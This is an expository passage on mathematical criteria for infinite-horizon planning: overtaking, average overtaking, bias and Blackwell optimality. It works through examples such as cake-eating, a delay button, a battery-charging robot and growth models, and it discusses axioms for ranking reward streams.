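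With the button, this planner always finds that it should press at the last step of its window. For any N of 2 or more, the last step is never the current one, so it never presses. A planner with N = 1 considers only the current step, so it presses immediately and collects 2. Extending the window beyond one step therefore makes the result worse, however long the finite window is. For the same reason, a planner with N of 2 or more never consumes growing capital.

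The cake has a different outcome. If the remaining cake is x, the best N-step plan is to eat x/N at each step. The planner eats x/N, is left with (1 − 1/N)x, and solves again for N steps instead of the N − 1 steps that remained in its first plan. It therefore eats 1/N of what is left at every step, and its slice at step t is

(1/N)·(1 − 1/N)^(t−1).

A planner that discounts with factor γ and has reward ln c behaves in the same way. It maximises Σ γ^(t−1)·ln c_t, subject to the slices adding up to x. At the best plan, moving a crumb between two steps gains nothing, so γ^(t−1)/c_t must have the same value at every step, and c_t must be proportional to γ^(t−1). These terms sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the slices add up to x only if

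c_1 = (1 − γ)x.

The discounting planner eats a share 1 − γ of what is left at every step, because its problem has the same form each time. Setting γ = 1 − 1/N makes this share 1/N, so the two planners eat the same amount at every step.

The match holds for any re-solving planner whose reward has diminishing returns, because equal slices are then best over any fixed window. (A discounter with reward √c would also eat the share 1/N, but with γ = √(1 − 1/N).) A designer who replaces the discount factor with a moving window therefore still gets an impatient planner. With N = 10, the first slice is a tenth of the cake and the 23rd is about a hundredth, although the planner gives every step in the window the same weight each time it solves the problem.

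The planner does eat, however, and with reward √c its total over all time is about 2√N, or 6.2 for N = 10 and 20 for N = 100, whereas the limit plan earns nothing. No window length N is best, because a longer window always gives a larger total.

### When re-solving stays close to a best plan

At the fork with three corridors, a planner with a window of at least 17 steps takes corridor C, the best plan, and then has no more choices to make. The economy with output k^a and reward ln c is a harder test because the planner must choose again at every step. With a moving window of N steps, it always saves the share of output that the finite-horizon optimum saves with N steps left.

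Cai and Nitta also solve the discounted version of this economy, in which the best plan saves the share aβ when the discount factor is β. The re-solving planner therefore acts like a discounter with

β = (1 − a^(N−1))/(1 − a^N).

As a approaches 1, this tends to 1 − 1/N, the factor for the cake, which is the case where capital kept for the next step neither grows nor shrinks. For a = 1/3 the results are very different:

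| Window N | Share saved | Equivalent discount factor | Equivalent factor for the cake | Long-run loss per step from under-saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.923 | 0.667 | 0.0023 |
| 5 | 0.331 | 0.992 | 0.800 | 0.000026 |
| 10 | 0.33332 | 0.99997 | 0.900 | 0.0000000004 |

Each extra step in the window cuts the error in the saving rate to about a third, and the long-run loss, which depends on the square of the error, to about a ninth. Repeating the error also does limited damage in the economy. If the planner keeps saving slightly too little, capital settles at a slightly lower level, whereas cake eaten too early is gone for good.

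Even so, the re-solving planner is not overtaking optimal in this economy for any fixed N. In the long run it loses the same small amount at every step, so the plan that saves exactly a third eventually gets ahead of it by any given margin. The loss reaches one unit of reward after roughly 39,000 steps with N = 5, and after about two billion with N = 10. The difference affects the ranking but hardly matters for a machine that will run for a million steps.

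Turnpike results suggest that we can expect this good behaviour more generally when the finite-horizon optima approach a good limit plan quickly as the horizon grows and small errors in following that plan do not build up. Convergence is not enough if the limit plan is bad. The button's finite-horizon optima agree with their limit plan on the first step whenever N is 2 or more, so re-solving follows that plan exactly and earns nothing.

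The designer can remove the remaining error in the ln c economy by putting a value on the capital left at the end of each window. The right value is the best plan's lasting lead over the golden rule, which is ½·ln(k/k̄) for a = 1/3. If a planner with output y looks only one step ahead but adds this value to its reward, it maximises ln c + ½·ln(y − c), apart from a constant. The solution is c = 2y/3, so the planner saves exactly a third of its output, and a window of one step is long enough.

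Assigning a finite value to an unpressed button at the end of the window doesn't help a planner that looks two or more steps ahead. Whatever value the designer chooses, pressing at the next step yields a reward 1 higher than pressing now, so pressing now is never the best choice. A planner that solves the problem once for T = 100 and follows that plan collects a reward of 101.

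## Planners with finitely many states: cycles and averaging

The cakes, buttons and growing stocks that make endless delay attractive all have infinitely many states. Most machine planners instead use an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Delay can't keep raising the prize in such a model, because rewards have a maximum and the planner must keep returning to earlier states. But a cycle of two states is still enough to leave a planner without an overtaking optimal policy.

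### Expected totals and single runs

When outcomes are random, the overtaking criterion as described so far compares expected total rewards. *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* also applies it to the actual total rewards of individual runs, and the two versions can give different results.

Suppose a policy earns 1 at the first step and then gains or loses 1 on a fair coin flip at every later step, while the only alternative earns nothing. The policy's expected cumulative lead is 1 at every step, so it overtakes the alternative in expectation. In a single run, however, its lead is a random walk that, with probability 1, is both above and below zero infinitely often, so comparing the policies run by run ranks neither above the other.

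Expected totals suit a designer who runs many copies of a machine and cares about their combined reward, but a designer with one machine may care more about how a typical run turns out. Jonsson's criteria use expected totals, and so does the rest of this section.

### A three-state cycle

Jonsson adapts his three-state example from a 1968 paper by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller. It can be pictured as a robot with a battery. When the battery is full, the robot does a job worth 2, which empties the battery. When the battery is empty, the robot recharges and earns nothing. The robot has a choice only at the start, when it can either do a job at once or first run an errand that is worth c and leaves the battery full.

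- Job first gives the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- Errand first gives the stream c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

The lead of job first over errand first is 2 − c at odd steps and −c at even steps. If c is 0 or less, the lead is never negative, so job first is better. If c is 2 or more, the lead is never positive, so errand first is better. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign forever, so the criterion doesn't rank the two.

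Randomising doesn't help. If the robot chooses job first with probability p, its expected lead over errand first is p times the lead it would have by choosing job first with certainty, which still changes sign. The robot has no choices after the first step, so there are no other policies to consider. For any c between 0 and 2, every policy is weakly maximal and none is overtaking optimal, so the result doesn't depend on one special value of c.

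Taking the limit of finite-horizon optima fails too. Job first is best when the horizon T is odd, with a total of T + 1, and errand first is best when T is even, with a total of T + c. The best first action alternates as the horizon grows, so there is no limit plan. A planner that re-solves the problem over a moving window chooses based on whether the window length is odd or even. With c = 1.9 and a window of 101 steps, it does the job first, which puts its total 0.1 ahead of errand first at odd steps and 1.9 behind at even steps.

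If c = 1, the best total V_T is T + 1 at every horizon, but the action that achieves it keeps changing. The best total can therefore grow steadily even if the best policy never settles down. Federgruen and Schweitzer review results about both the totals and the sets of optimal policies as the planning period grows in *A Survey of Asymptotic Value-Iteration for Undiscounted Markovian Decision Processes*.

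### Gain and bias

A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. Its gain g(s) is its long-run average reward from the starting state s. Its bias h(s) is its lasting lead or lag relative to that average, defined as the limit, as N grows, of the mean of S_T − T·g(s) over the horizons T = 1 to N. If S_T − T·g(s) converges as T grows, the bias is its limit.

Ambainis, Doriguello and Lim (2025), in *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way*, set out the two equations that connect these quantities. If the policy earns r(s) in state s and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s), then

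g(s) = Σ p(s′|s)·g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′|s)·h(s′).

In the first equation, the gain expected after one step equals the current gain. The second splits the value of a state into the current reward and the value of the next state. Adding a constant to h leaves both equations true, so we also require h to average zero over the states that the policy keeps visiting.

For the robot, the second equation gives g + h(empty) = h(full) and g + h(full) = 2 + h(empty). Adding these gives 2g = 2, so the gain is 1 and h(full) − h(empty) is also 1. The robot spends half its time in each state, so the biases must be ½ and −½. The start then has a bias of

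- 2 − 1 − ½ = ½ with job first
- c − 1 + ½ = c − ½ with errand first.

Both policies have the same gain, but job first has at least as large a bias exactly when c is at most 1.

The bias does the work that the price of capital did in the growth models. When the gain is the same in every state, adding up the second equation over T steps cancels every bias except the first and last:

S_T = T·g + h(starting state) − expected h(state after step T).

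A planner can therefore raise its total at T by ending in a state with a low bias, such as the empty battery, just as a growing economy can by consuming its capital. If the probability of each state converges, the last term tends to zero and the running total stays close to T·g + h. The robot's battery alternates forever, so the last term keeps switching between ½ and −½, and the overtaking criterion gives no ranking.

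### Averaging the leads

Arthur Veinott proposed a remedy in 1966, which is to average the leads before taking the lower limit. Under average overtaking, u is at least as good as v when

lim inf (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_T)/T ≥ 0 as T → ∞,

where D_t is u's lead at step t. In the robot's case the leads alternate between 2 − c and −c, so their average tends to 1 − c. Job first is better if c is below 1, errand first is better if c is above 1, and they tie at c = 1. This agrees with the bias, since ½ − (c − ½) = 1 − c.

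The average is the expected lead at shutdown if the machine is switched off after a number of steps drawn uniformly from 1 to T. A designer who does not know whether shutdown will come at an odd or even step has no reason to leave the choice undecided just because the lead alternates.

A policy that is best under average overtaking can still be behind at infinitely many steps. With c = 0.9, job first is 0.9 behind errand first at every even step. But if the best gain is the same from every state, the formula for S_T implies that a policy with the best possible bias never trails any rival by more than the difference between the largest and smallest values of that bias. The same bound holds against the finite-horizon optimum at every T, whereas weak maximality alone allows swings that grow without limit.

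### Discount factors close to 1

Another approach is to discount and then let the discount factor γ approach 1. For the robot, the discounted value of job first minus that of errand first is

2/(1 + γ) − c.

As γ tends to 1, this difference also tends to 1 − c. The agreement comes from an expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher trace to David Blackwell's 1962 paper. A stationary policy's discounted value is

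g/(1 − γ) + h + (an error that vanishes as γ tends to 1).

With a full battery, for example, the robot's discounted value is 2/(1 − γ²), which equals 1/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 + γ). The first term is the gain of 1 divided by 1 − γ, and the second tends to the bias of ½ as γ approaches 1.

When γ is close to 1, the gain term dominates, and the bias determines which of the policies with equal gains is better. A policy is 0-discount optimal if, as γ tends to 1, the lower limit of its discounted value minus any other policy's is at least zero. Jonsson calls this 1-optimality. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) similarly calls a policy bias optimal if the largest gap, over all states, between its discounted value and the best possible one tends to zero as γ tends to 1.

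A Blackwell optimal policy meets a stricter condition. It must be exactly optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1, so a gap that merely shrinks to zero disqualifies it. The robot has such a policy for every c:

| c | Lead of job first at odd and even steps | Overtaking | Average overtaking and bias | Blackwell optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0 | job first | job first | job first |
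| 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | no ranking | job first | job first |
| 1 | 1, −1 | no ranking | tie | job first |
| 1.5 | 0.5, −1.5 | no ranking | errand first | errand first |
| 2 | 0, −2 | errand first | errand first | errand first |

At c = 1 the two policies have the same gain and bias, but job first earns its reward slightly earlier. Its discounted value is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below 1, so Blackwell optimality selects job first. This tie-break favors earlier reward, and it is debatable whether a planner that values all dates equally should use it. The two policies are equally good by the planner's own undiscounted standard.

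Veinott later defined a sequence of criteria between these two, called n-discount optimality. To apply one, we divide the difference between two policies' discounted values by (1 − γ)^n and then let γ tend to 1. Setting n = −1 compares gains, n = 0 compares biases, and higher values break any remaining ties. Dewanto and Gallagher report that the criterion is equivalent to Blackwell optimality once n reaches the number of states.

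### Which criterion implies which

An overtaking optimal policy is also optimal under average overtaking, because if the leads eventually stay above −ε, their running average eventually stays above −ε′ for any ε′ > ε. Yu and Heidt (2026) recount in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that in a finite MDP, the same policies are optimal under average overtaking, 0-discount optimality and bias optimality. These policies include every Blackwell optimal policy, and all of them have the highest gain.

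None of the one-way implications can be reversed. A robot that passes up a bonus of 1,000 can have the highest gain but not the best bias. When c = 1, doing the errand first is bias optimal but not Blackwell optimal. When c = 0.5, doing the job first is Blackwell optimal but not overtaking optimal.

Overtaking optimality doesn't imply Blackwell optimality either. If a robot receives a single reward for reaching a target, arriving early and arriving late are equally good under the overtaking criterion, but only the earliest arrival is Blackwell optimal. A Blackwell-optimal robot therefore hurries even without a penalty for each step.

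In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use this property to shorten the reasoning that language models write before answering. They prove that, when only a correct final answer earns a reward, a Blackwell optimal policy maximises the chance of success and, among policies that do so, takes the fewest steps on average. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting the reward more for longer reasoning shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy.

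The discount factor γ still has to be close enough to 1. In a version of their example, one policy always succeeds, at step 3 or step 4 with equal chance, while another stops at step 2 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A planner with γ below about 0.93 prefers the less reliable policy.

### Why a stationary optimal policy exists

Every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy that is stationary, and therefore a stationary policy that is optimal under average overtaking. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recalls the classical reason before extending the idea to planners that care about risk. The proof has four steps:

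1. For each γ below 1, some stationary policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting state, even against policies that use the whole history.
2. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many such policies.
3. Each policy's discounted value is the solution of a set of linear equations whose coefficients involve γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different ratios of this kind can be equal at only finitely many values of γ.
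4. Beyond the last of these crossings, the order of the policies no longer changes. A policy that is optimal at one γ in this final interval is therefore optimal throughout it.

The discounted values of the robot's two policies cross once, at γ = 2/c − 1. This is 0.82 for c = 1.1, 0.98 for c = 1.01 and 0.998 for c = 1.001. At c = 1, job first is optimal for every γ below 1. Small changes in the model can therefore move the threshold toward 1 and then remove it, so a designer can't safely assume that a factor such as 0.99 is close enough to 1.

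### How policy iteration finds it

Policy iteration starts with any stationary policy and repeatedly improves it. Each round has the following steps:

1. Solve the linear equations for the current policy's gain and bias.
2. In each state, look for an action that leads to a higher expected gain.
3. If no state has one, keep only the actions that tie on gain, and look for one with a larger r(s) + Σ p(s′|s)·h(s′).
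4. If that also fails, compare the remaining ties by a bias of the next order, and so on.

Each change improves the gain, or keeps the gain unchanged and improves the bias, or keeps both unchanged and improves a higher-order bias, so the procedure can't return to an earlier policy. Since there are finitely many policies, it eventually stops.

Suppose the robot starts with errand first and c = 0.5. The gain is 1 everywhere, so step 2 changes nothing. In step 3, the errand scores 0.5 + ½ = 1 and the job scores 2 − ½ = 1.5, so the robot switches. If c = 1, both score 1.5 and the robot has to compare them at the next order.

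*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines this next bias by replacing the reward in each state with minus the ordinary bias and calculating the bias again. The robot's next bias is ¼ with an empty battery and −¼ with a full one. Its ordinary bias at the start is the same either way, but the job is better because it leads to the empty battery, where the next bias is higher.

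Stopping at step 3 can leave a planner with a bad policy. For example, suppose a button works only once and gives a reward of 1 whenever the planner presses it. The best possible bias is 1 before pressing and 0 afterwards. Pressing scores 1 + 0 and waiting scores 0 + 1, so both satisfy the equation for the best bias, but a planner that always waits gets no reward.

Yu and Heidt give the equation that breaks such ties. The planner solves a second problem, restricted to the tied actions, in which the reward is minus the best bias. Waiting forever then averages −1 per step, while pressing leads to a long-run average of zero, so the planner presses.

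### Learning and computing the policy

Looking for a higher gain matters most when some decisions are irreversible. A robot that descends a steep slope may be unable to climb back, so its gain depends on where it is, and a mistake may reduce its reward at every later step. Yu and Heidt present learning algorithms for such problems that require the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The algorithms divide the states into regions within which the planner can always return to where it was, learn the best gain inside each region, and then decide whether to stay or leave.

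To look for a policy with nearly the best bias, the algorithm subtracts the learned gain from every reward and solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1. Without that subtraction, the discounted values would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. The algorithm then breaks the ties by solving a second learning problem with the reward reversed, as in the button example. With γ close enough to 1 and small enough tolerances, it eventually produces a bias optimal policy.

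Noisy data also cause difficulty, because ties depend on exact equality. In an example from Boone and Tuynman, one policy earns an average of 2 and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is zero, the first policy is better because it has a larger immediate reward. But a learner that chooses the best policy for its estimated model will choose the second whenever its estimate of θ is even slightly positive.

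The algorithm treats policies as tied if they differ by less than a tolerance, which shrinks as t^(−1/4) after t observations. The noise shrinks faster than the tolerance, so the probability of error tends to zero for gain, bias and every higher order up to Blackwell optimality.

The learner may still never be able to confirm that it has finished. Boone and Tuynman consider models in which the planner can get from any state to any other. They prove that a learner can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias, even if the designer wants only the highest gain. In their example, the model with θ = 0 has a unique bias optimal policy, but no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive θ.

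When the model is known, the remaining problem is computation. In *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) represent each policy's value as a ratio of polynomials in γ and compare these ratios just below γ = 1, so they don't have to choose a numerical γ. For deterministic MDPs, this gives the first algorithm for Blackwell optimal policies whose number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the rewards have. For stochastic MDPs, it gives the first whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

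*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses Blackwell thresholds in games between two players. "Smoothed" refers to running time after slight random changes to the input. The robot's cycle suggests why such changes can help. Its threshold is extremely close to 1 only when c is just above 1, and a randomly changed c seldom is.

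### When an overtaking optimal policy does exist

A finite MDP always has a policy that is optimal under average overtaking, and some planners also have one that is optimal under the stronger overtaking criterion. This happens, for example, when the expected total reward converges under every policy, as it does for a robot rewarded only for reaching a target.

When a planner's total reward is infinite, a value-loss argument like the one for growth models gives a sufficient condition for overtaking optimality. Suppose the best gain is the same from every state, and let h be the best bias. The loss from an action is how far r + Σ p(s′)·h(s′) falls below its maximum over the actions available in that state. A stationary policy is overtaking optimal if it is the only one that never incurs a loss and if the probability of being in each state converges under it.

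To see why, consider any rival, including one that changes its behaviour over time. Its expected total is

S_T = T·g + h(starting state) − expected h(state after step T) − total expected loss.

With finitely many actions, every nonzero loss is at least some fixed positive amount. If the expected number of loss-incurring actions the rival takes is infinite, it falls behind without limit. Otherwise, it almost surely ends up following the lossless policy. The expected bias of its current state then tends to zero, as it does under that policy, so the rival can't finish ahead. *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* also works from a solution of the optimality equation, and derives sufficient and necessary conditions for finite state spaces.

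The robot with the battery fails this condition only because its cycle keeps switching between battery states forever. Suppose that at each step of the cycle it has a 1 per cent chance of staying in the same battery state instead of switching, with the reward unchanged. The swings in the lead then shrink by 2 per cent per step, and the lead converges to about 0.99 − c. The verdict is therefore almost the same as under averaging, with job first overtaking errand first if c is below about 0.99 and the reverse if c is above it.

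But randomness alone is not enough if several actions incur no loss. In one example, a planner is either up or down and starts down. It earns 1 whenever it moves up and loses 1 whenever it moves down, so its expected running total is the probability that it is up. When it is down, it can climb, which moves it up with probability 0.9, or rest, which moves it up with probability 0.1. When it is up, it stays up with probability 0.1 and falls with probability 0.9.

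If a planner always climbs, its probability of being up tends to 0.5. If it alternates between resting and climbing, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.82, 0.1, 0.82, …, so it is ahead of the planner that always climbs at every other step. A third policy can start the same alternation one step later. To be at least as good as both alternating policies, a policy would need a probability of nearly 0.82 or more at every late step. But a planner that is up with probability 0.82 can be up with probability at most 0.244 one step later. So no policy is overtaking optimal, even though the probability of being up converges under every stationary policy.

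Average overtaking works here. If x is the probability of being up now, the probability one step later is at most 0.9 − 0.8x. The long-run average of x is therefore at most 0.5, and always climbing achieves this bound.

Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, attribute the first example of this kind to Brown. In Brown's model, too, no policy is overtaking optimal, but one stationary policy beats all the other stationary ones. Nowak and Vega-Amaya give a model, with state probabilities that converge at a geometric rate, in which no stationary policy beats all the others under a stricter criterion, "strong" overtaking.

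Jonsson cites this example as one with no overtaking optimal policy even among stationary policies. That is true only under the stricter standard, which rules out a recurring shortfall even if it shrinks to zero. A lead of 1, −½, ¼, −⅛, … keeps changing sign, so it fails this standard, but its lower limit is zero. When the state probabilities converge in a finite MDP, the lead of one stationary policy over another with the same gain converges to the difference in their biases. A bias optimal policy is then at least as good as every other stationary policy under the lower limit, and only policies that change over time can prevent it from being optimal.

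The strict comparison in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* can favour a strategy that is slower on average. A strategy that gives a robot a 50% chance of reaching its target at each step takes 2 steps on average, but one that is certain to arrive at step 3 is more likely to have reached the target by step 3 and by every later step.

The paper gives an example in which every strategy loses to some other strategy. It also proves that such cases are exceptional when only stationary strategies are compared. If the transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, one deterministic stationary strategy overtakes every other stationary strategy.

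### Infinitely many states

The existence proof for Blackwell optimality relies on having finitely many policies to compare. Without that, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist, even when rewards are bounded. In the earlier example of a button with a prize of n/(n + 1) at step n, waiting one more step is worthwhile if γ is above 1 − 1/(n + 1)². With γ = 0.99, the planner is indifferent between steps 9 and 10, and with γ = 0.9999, between steps 99 and 100. Every discount factor has a best time to press, but that time grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ close to 1. No policy is optimal under average overtaking either.

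Jonsson notes that an average overtaking optimal policy is always 0-discount optimal, but that the converse can fail outside finite MDPs.

An infinite state space doesn't always cause these failures. The economy with reward ln c has an overtaking optimal plan even though it has a continuum of possible capital stocks. Hordijk and Yushkevich (1999), in *Blackwell optimality in the class of all policies in Markov decision chains*, study models with very general state spaces and unbounded rewards. They prove that a stationary policy that is Blackwell optimal among stationary policies is also Blackwell optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. In the models they cover, a designer who has found such a policy gains nothing by giving the planner a longer memory.

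## Weaker standards and fuller rankings

When no plan is at least as good as every other, a designer can accept a plan that meets a weaker standard or adopt a ranking that compares more pairs of plans. Each approach helps with some of the earlier examples, but neither helps with the button whose prize keeps growing.

### Asking less of the plan

A plan is weakly maximal as long as no other plan overtakes it. In the three-state cycle, the robot can either do its job first or run an errand worth c first. Both choices are weakly maximal whenever c is between 0 and 2, so this standard doesn't help the robot choose. In the button example, no plan is weakly maximal.

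Efficiency, or finite optimality, is an even weaker standard. A plan is efficient if no other plan can reach the same state at the same step with a higher running total. The control theorist Hubert Halkin introduced a special case in 1974. Every weakly maximal plan is efficient. If a rival plan reached the original plan's state at step N with d more reward, the planner could follow the rival up to N and the original afterward. This combined plan would stay d ahead forever, so it would overtake the original.

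Schochetman and Smith prove that an efficient plan exists under mild conditions. They allow costs and rules to change over time, but require the available choices at each step to form a closed and bounded set. They also assume that either each step has finitely many possible states or the set of plans leading to a state varies continuously with that state. For each N, they collect the plans that reach their step-N state in the best possible way. A plan that does this for step N also does it for every earlier step, because otherwise the planner could improve its early part. The collections are therefore nested, and since each is closed and non-empty, at least one plan belongs to all of them.

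These conditions hold for the button, so an efficient plan must exist, and the only one is never to press. Pressing at step n is inefficient because pressing at n + 1 leads to the same pressed state with 1 more reward. Never pressing is efficient because no plan earns anything while the button is unpressed. In the cake and growing capital examples, too, the only efficient plan earns nothing.

If each step offers finitely many choices, the limit plan is always efficient. This is because, for any N, its first N steps match those of some finite-horizon optimum, and a finite-horizon optimum reaches each of its states with the most reward possible.

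Elsewhere, efficiency rules out very few plans. It compares two plans only if they reach the same state at the same step, so all three corridors at the fork are efficient, including corridor A. Both of the robot's choices are efficient even if the errand is worth −1,000, because its battery is always full under one plan when it is empty under the other.

In one of Schochetman and Smith's examples, a planner can improve a process at a cost of 1 per step, and after k improvements it can stop and incur a cost of 1/(k + 1) per step forever. Only one path leads to each state, so every plan is efficient, including improving forever at a cost of 1 per step. No plan is optimal by any of their other criteria, because making one more improvement before stopping always lowers the total cost eventually.

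Efficiency is more useful when different paths can reach the same state at the same time. Suppose the robot can also idle for a step, which earns nothing and leaves its battery unchanged. If it does the job and then idles, its battery is empty after two steps and its total reward is 2. If it runs the −1,000 errand and then does the job, its battery is also empty after two steps, but its total is −998. Running the errand first is therefore no longer efficient.

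More generally, suppose that each step costs at most B, and that a planner following any plan can join any other plan's path within R steps. Then an efficient plan's total cost never exceeds a rival's by more than RB. As in Zaslavski's argument for shrinking rewards, the planner could follow the rival until shortly before the horizon and then join the efficient plan's path, which adds at most RB to the rival's cost. The efficient plan therefore has the best long-run average. If the cost per step also shrinks to zero, so does the cost of joining, and Schochetman and Smith conclude that every efficient plan is overtaking optimal.

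### Axioms for a ranking

To rank more pairs, a designer needs a principle for deciding how to rank them. Jonsson lists five axioms for rankings of bounded reward streams. Below, u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v, u ≻ v that u is better, and u ~ v that they are equally good. The stream u_[n] is u with every reward after step n replaced by zero.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
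| More is better | Raising some rewards and lowering none improves a stream | If u_t ≥ v_t for all t and u_t > v_t for some t, then u ≻ v |
| Equal dates | Swapping the rewards at two dates makes no difference | If u is v with two entries exchanged, then u ~ v |
| Finite comparisons | A stream that is better at every late enough cut-off is at least as good | If u_[n] ≻ v_[n] for all n ≥ N, then u ≽ v |
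| Stationarity | Putting the same reward in front of both streams changes nothing | (c, u) ≽ (c, v) exactly when u ≽ v |
| Invariance to shifts | Adding the same stream to both changes nothing | If u ≽ v, then u + a ≽ v + a |

Overtaking and average overtaking satisfy all five axioms. Ranking by long-run average violates the first because it ignores a bonus of 1,000. Discounting violates the second, the equal-dates axiom. Blackwell's criterion also violates the second because it breaks ties in favour of earlier reward, so a designer who accepts that axiom should not use that tie-break.

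The first two axioms alone rule out a best plan for the button. Moving a prize of n + 1 from step n to step n + 1 makes no difference, and raising it to n + 2 is an improvement, so pressing later is always better. Pressing at any step is also better than never pressing. A designer who wants a best plan must give up one of these two axioms or change the problem.

If we also require invariance to shifts, finite totals matter. A stream whose only reward is d at one date is then as good as one whose only reward is d at another date. Adding any third stream to both preserves the tie, so moving reward between two dates never changes a stream's rank. If two streams differ only in their first N steps, we can therefore move all the reward from those steps to step 1, and the stream with the larger total is better.

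Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra built a ranking on this idea in 2007. Under it, u is at least as good as v if, for some step N,

S_N(u) ≥ S_N(v), and u_t ≥ v_t at every step after N.

Any ranking that satisfies the first two axioms and invariance to shifts must agree with these results. But the condition leaves many easy cases unranked. For example, the stream 3, 0, 3, 0, … has a higher running total than 1, 1, 1, … at every step, and its lead grows without limit, but the condition doesn't rank them because the first stream has a smaller reward at every other step. Ranking them requires the finite-comparisons axiom.

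Basu and Mitra's ranking, though sparser, can still be enough to choose a growth plan. A plan that no rival overtakes is also unbeaten under their ranking, because whenever that ranking places one stream above another, the better stream overtakes the other. But a plan can be unbeaten under their ranking and still be overtaken. Kuntal Banerjee and Mitra studied one-good economies that need not have diminishing returns, and found that the two sets of unbeaten plans are the same under what they call the Phelps–Koopmans condition. Under this condition, any plan whose capital stays above the golden rule level by a fixed margin from some date onward is wasteful, meaning that another plan would provide more consumption at some date and no less at any other. They also give an example in which the condition fails and the two sets differ.

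### Why the axioms lead to average overtaking

Jonsson's main theorem concerns finite MDPs. If a stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy under a ranking that satisfies the five axioms, then it is also average overtaking optimal among stationary policies.

The robot with c = ½ shows why. Let u be the job-first stream 2, 0, 2, 0, …, so that errand first gives (½, u). Suppose some ranking makes errand first at least as good:

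1. By assumption, (½, u) ≽ u.
2. By stationarity, (½, ½, u) ≽ (½, u), so (½, ½, u) ≽ u.
3. The running totals of (½, ½, u) are ½, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, …, and those of u are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, ….
4. The stream u is at least 1 ahead at every step. It would still be ahead if its first reward were ½ lower, so u is strictly better than (½, ½, u), which contradicts step 2.

The same argument works for any c below 1, and a matching argument rules out job first when c is above 1. Average overtaking gives the same results.

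For the general proof, let D be the sequence of leads of one stationary policy's stream u over another's stream v. If the two streams have different long-run averages, the lead of the one with the higher average grows without limit, so finite comparisons favour it. If the averages are equal, we use the identity

u − v = D − (0, D),

which holds because each step's difference in reward is the change in the lead. By invariance to shifts, u ≽ v exactly when D ≽ (0, D). So we can treat the leads themselves as a reward stream and ask whether delaying it by one step would improve it.

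Suppose D ≽ (0, D) but the long-run average of D is negative. Applying stationarity repeatedly shows that D is at least as good as D delayed by n steps, with n zeros in front. At any horizon from n onward, the delayed stream's total leaves out the last n entries in D's total. If n is large, those entries have a negative sum, so the delayed stream is ahead by a fixed margin at every such horizon and must be strictly better. This contradiction shows that the average of D must be zero or more, which is the test for average overtaking.

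The last step requires the average of n consecutive leads to be close to the long-run average wherever the n leads begin. Jonsson shows that this holds for stationary policies in a finite MDP, since their rewards approach a repeating cycle. It can fail for policies that change over time.

The overtaking criterion satisfies all five axioms and can still leave the robot's two choices unranked, so the theorem doesn't imply that the axioms always determine a policy. But the axioms do rule out any other choice, and a designer who wants a different result for the robot must give up an axiom.

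Jonsson gives two ways to turn the axioms into a full description of average overtaking on the streams that stationary policies produce. One requires the ranking to compare every pair of these streams and to have no sudden jumps. The other keeps only the first and last axioms and adds a "compensation principle" from earlier work with Mark Voorneveld, under which a single reward equal to a stream's long-run average exactly makes up for delaying the stream by one step. The job-first stream averages 1, so an errand with a reward of 1 compensates the robot for starting its job a step late.

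If the equal-dates axiom is strengthened to allow infinitely many swaps, a planner can't satisfy it along with both stationarity and the first axiom. The stronger axiom would make u = 1, 0, 1, 0, … as good as (0, u) = 0, 1, 0, 1, …. By stationarity, (0, u) would then be as good as (0, 0, u) = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so u would be as good as (0, 0, u). But u has 1 more reward at the first step and the same reward at every other step, so the first axiom makes it strictly better.

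### No explicit ranking compares everything

Average overtaking still leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proves that even for streams of 0s and 1s, no explicitly definable ranking can compare every pair, treat dates equally and count it as an improvement when infinitely many 0s become 1s.

The proof starts with any infinite list of steps n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … and defines two streams that take turns earning 1 per step. The first earns from n₁ until n₂, the second from n₂ until n₃, the first again until n₄, and so on. Lauwers shows that deleting some steps from the list can always reverse whether a complete ranking puts the second stream above the first. If the second stream is better, deleting n₁ is enough, because the old second stream becomes the first, and the new second stream is the old first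 one without its opening block of 1s. If the second stream isn't better, deleting n₁ and suitable later steps merges blocks of reward so that the new second stream is better.

The timetables for which the second stream is better therefore form what mathematicians call a non-Ramsey set, meaning that every infinite timetable contains one infinite part that is in the set and another that is outside it. The name refers to the same Frank Ramsey who wrote about saving. He proved that nothing similar can happen with finite groups. If we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, for example, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. For infinite groups, proving that a non-Ramsey set exists requires a strong form of the axiom of choice, the assumption that one can select an element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for the selection.

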